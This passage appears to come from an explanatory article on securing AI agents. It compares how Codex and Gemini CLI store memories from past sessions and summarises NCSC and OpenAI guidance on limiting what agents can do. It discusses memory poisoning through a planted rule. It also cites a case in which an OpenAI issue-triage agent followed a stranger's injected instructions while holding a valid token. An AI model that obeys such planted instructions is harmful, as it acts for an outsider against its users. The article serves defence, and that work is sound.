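Memory is harder to protect because it is useful only if the agent can write to it. In Codex, a sandboxed helper without network access turns past sessions into memories, with no approval step. Gemini CLI places the lessons it extracts from past sessions in an inbox, where the user decides which to keep. The inbox protects better against a planted rule, provided the user reads its contents.

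### Guidance from Britain's cyber agency and OpenAI

David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises restricting what a deceived agent can do, which supports the Rule of Two's approach. But the advice is general and doesn't settle details such as how long an approval should last.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do. Security teams should therefore verify who the agent is acting for. In OpenAI's own workflow for duplicate issues, the second pass held a valid token even when it was following a stranger's instructions, so checking the token alone would have revealed nothing wrong.
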